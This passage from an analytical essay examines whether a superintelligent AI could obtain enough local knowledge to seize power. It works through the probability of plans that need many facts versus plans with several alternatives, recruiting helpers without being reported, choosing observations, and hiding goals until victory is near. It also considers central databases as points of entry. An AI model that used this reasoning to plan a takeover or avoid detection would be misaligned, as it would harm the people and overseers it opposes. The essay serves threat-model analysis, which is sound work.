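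They then list ways to shorten the wait. A reasoner might find that old observations already contain the answer. It might replace a slow test with a faster one, run many unreliable tests at once, or combine several experiments and separate the results afterwards. It might also build something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. Their example is the GPS satellites, which they say had one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

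Most of these methods would work for local facts too, but re-examining old observations helps only if they depend on the fact. Preparing for every guess is practical when there is one unknown with a few possible answers. Twenty independent yes-or-no unknowns have more than a million combinations, but an agent that can deal with each unknown separately needs only forty preparations, such as a boat in case the bridge is closed and a lorry in case it is open. If the right preparation for one unknown depends on all the others, the agent may need a preparation for every combination.

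The commenters on Lee's essay had a similar argument about rockets. The essay's defender said that no simulation could replace every physical test, partly because a supplier might give the wrong specifications for a part. A critic replied that engineers build new skyscrapers without first watching prototypes collapse, and that an AI could inspect the part. Both examples fit the distinction between regularities and local conditions. Engineers can calculate how a new tower will stand because the laws of mechanics are the same everywhere, but they still drill at each site to find out what is in the ground. An AI that inspects the part is also collecting new data. The critic's stronger point was that an AI could run some tests and still stay ahead of its opponents, as long as it needed few enough.

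### Control as a substitute for prediction

Another reply to Heninger and Johnson is that an agent can sometimes control what it can't predict. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another. Left alone, it swings chaotically, but a rapid vibration can hold it upright. A comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues more generally that the more control an agent has over outcomes, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts.

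Some readers of Heninger and Johnson argued that an agent could steer a chaotic system with an arbitrarily weak push. Others objected that the agent would have to know the system's present state to choose the right push. If an error doubles every day, it grows to 1,024 times its original size after ten days without correction. An agent that measures and corrects the system every morning keeps the error from growing to much more than twice the uncertainty of a single measurement. It doesn't need a ten-day forecast, but it does need ten new measurements and a way to push the system.

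Control by force can require less knowledge. Parking a lorry across a bridge stops traffic without any need to predict who would have driven over it. But it takes a lorry, a driver and access to the bridge, and an AI at the start of a bid for power may have none of these. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which treats understanding and acting as one capacity. The objection applies here because the argument that an AI could use force where it lacks knowledge assumes it already has some of the power it is trying to get.

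### Plans that need every fact and plans that need one success

Suppose a plan works only if the AI is right about twenty independent facts, and it is 95% sure of each. The chance that it is right about all of them is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

If a plan depends on 20 independent facts and the AI is 99% sure of each, the plan has an 82% chance of success. To raise that to 95%, the AI would have to be about 99.7% sure of every fact. The sceptics' view rests on this arithmetic, since an AI can be very good at inferring local facts and still fail at a plan that depends on many of them.

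Now suppose the AI has five independent ways to reach its goal, each with a 50% chance of working. It fails only if all five fail:

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

This AI knows much less about each route than the other knew about each fact, yet it is far more likely to succeed.

A coup resembles the twenty-fact plan. The conspirators may have to seize several buildings in the same hour, with the right guards on duty and the right bridges open, and one mistake can warn the government before the conspirators can correct it. Breaking into any one of many computers, or finding any one supplier who asks no questions, is more like the plan with five alternatives, but only while failures do the attacker little harm and nobody notices them.

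Suppose an AI asks strangers for help one at a time, and each has a 5% chance of agreeing. If it asks a hundred strangers, the chance that at least one agrees is 99.4%. But if 2% of those who refuse also report the request, and a single report ends the plan, the chance of finding a helper before somebody reports it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02), or about 72%. Asking more people can't improve this figure, because every further request also risks a report. An AI that tried to collect local facts by asking for them would face the same risk in Lee's suspicious organisation.

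Most real plans combine the two patterns, with several stages that must all succeed and some alternatives at each stage. If each of the twenty facts has an independent backup that is also 95% reliable, a stage fails only when both do, which happens one time in 400. The whole plan then succeeds 95% of the time instead of 36%. But if the backup fails for the same reason in half the cases where the first choice fails, the plan succeeds only 60% of the time.

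Correlated errors affect the two kinds of plan in opposite ways. Suppose the AI takes all twenty facts from one set of files that has a 96% chance of being current. If the files are current, each fact is 99% likely to be right, and if they are out of date, every fact is wrong. Overall, each fact is still about 95% likely to be right, but the errors now tend to occur together, so the AI is more likely to get all twenty right.

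Suppose all five alternatives depend on employees obeying a message that seems to come from their manager, and there is a 60% chance that they will. If they do, each alternative works five times in six; otherwise, none of them works. So each alternative still has a 50% chance of working.

| Plan | Independent errors | Shared source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty facts, all needed, each 95% likely to be right | 36% | 79% |
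| Five alternatives, one needed, each 50% likely to work | 97% | 60% |

Adding fifty more alternatives that rest on the same assumption would leave the figure at 60%. This weakens the optimistic calculation for an AI that makes all its estimates from one prior, because in a place that differs from the usual pattern, every alternative may fail at once. It also weakens the pessimistic calculation, because the twenty facts in a real plan are rarely independent.

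Trying several alternatives can work better when they cover different possibilities than when their chances of success are independent. If a key is in one of sixteen houses, each house may have only a 1/16 chance of containing it, but someone who can search all of them is certain to find it.

### Choosing the next observation

If a superintelligence can choose what to observe next, its data on a particular fact need not stay sparse. Suppose a key is equally likely to be in any of a town's 1,024 households. Ten yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining candidates, are enough to find the right household, while checking one house at a time would take about 512 visits on average. The difference comes entirely from the choice of questions, which a superintelligence should be very good at.

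The questions work only if someone or something can answer them. Answering "Is the key north of the main road?" requires a person who knows, or a search of everything north of the road. Answers may also be wrong, and if one in ten is wrong at random, each provides at most 0.53 bits. The AI then needs about 19 answers instead of ten, and more to be nearly certain.

Clever questions don't help an AI learn unrelated facts with fewer answers. If each of a town's 10,000 doors is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, independently of the others, the AI needs about 10,000 yes-or-no answers to learn the state of every door.

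The number of answers doesn't determine how long they take to collect. The AI could read ten thousand connected locks within a second, while getting a single answer from a cautious key-holder might take a month of conversation. A plan may also depend on only twenty of the doors, in which case the AI can ignore the other 9,980. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest where a plan depends on many unrelated facts that nothing already measures, or on facts that the AI can't check without alarming somebody.

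### Knowing which facts are guesses

To choose observations well, an AI has to know where it is likely to be wrong. An AI is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the statements it considers 80% likely are true. Calibration isn't enough, because an AI that gives each of twenty facts a probability of 95% may be calibrated on average and still not know which to check.

Suppose that sixteen of the twenty facts are 99% likely to be right and the other four only 79%. The average is still 95%, and without any checks the plan succeeds 33% of the time. If the AI can check four facts and adjust the plan for any it got wrong, the chance of success rises to 85% if it knows which four are least likely to be right, but only to about 42% if it picks four at random.

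An overconfident AI that was 99% sure of each fact but right about only 95% of them would expect the plan to succeed 82% of the time, and might go ahead when the real chance was 36%. A calibrated AI would see the risk and could gather more information, choose a different plan or wait. Yudkowsky writes in his list that an AI with goals of its own would hide them until it was nearly certain to win once it acted openly. If so, missing facts might delay a takeover without preventing it.

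However, waiting has risks. Suppose the AI has confirmed all twenty facts, and each has a 1% chance of changing in any week. The chance that none has changed is 82% after one week and 45% after four. If a plan needs all the facts to be true at once, the AI may therefore have to check them repeatedly shortly before it begins, when its opponents are most likely to notice. Lee also expects rival companies to release AIs of similar ability within a few months of the first superhuman one. If that is right, an AI that waits to become more certain may face stronger opponents.

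Those opponents would lack many facts as well. One side usually wins a battle even though generals go into it without knowing the enemy's plans. As the essay on weak superintelligence argued, an AI would only have to do better than the people opposing it. But those people would live in the places in question, and on Lee's account they would have their own AIs to help them use what they know.

### Collecting local knowledge at the centre

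Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how a central decision-maker could acquire local knowledge without inferring it. They model a company with a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. Headquarters can coordinate the cafés, but a manager who controls a café has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes. If the manager can't pass that knowledge on, local control works better in the model, as Hayek argued.

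AI changes the result in two ways. It turns more of what managers know into records that headquarters can own, and it lets headquarters process more of those records. Once the knowledge can be transferred, central control is certain to be more efficient in the model if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α (N + 1) / (N − 1))

where N is the number of sites, K is the number that headquarters can process, λ is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters coordinates the sites, and α is the share of the effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could obtain alone. With 100 cafés and α = 0.5, coordination would have to make effort about 7.6 times as valuable if headquarters could process only 20 of them. If it could process all 100, a factor of about 1.5 would be enough.

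Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give historical examples of how companies moved the knowledge. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples, based on customer forecasts. In 1987, Walmart began connecting its stores to headquarters by satellite, which let managers there see each product's sales as they happened and decide what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% now. This growth fits the theory, but much of it happened before modern AI and may have other causes.

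In these examples, headquarters learned about local conditions because somebody had arranged for machines or staff to report them. Walmart's managers knew how much peppermint ice cream one store had sold that morning because the store's tills recorded the sales and the network transmitted them, not because the managers inferred it from general knowledge of shoppers. The argument therefore supports the claim that a distant AI could have a great deal of local knowledge, but not the claim that it could deduce that knowledge from sparse data.

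The more data companies and governments collect in central systems, the fewer systems an AI seeking power would need to enter, or have permission to use, to learn thousands of local facts at once. The private databases Lee describes would offer less protection if a few of them held most of the knowledge.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some knowledge to stay local, including knowledge of rare situations with little data and of unusual personal preferences, though they think such cases will become a smaller part of the economy as AI improves. A bid for power could depend on such cases. For example, a company's records may show when every guard starts work but are unlikely to show which guard would disobey an order nobody has given before.
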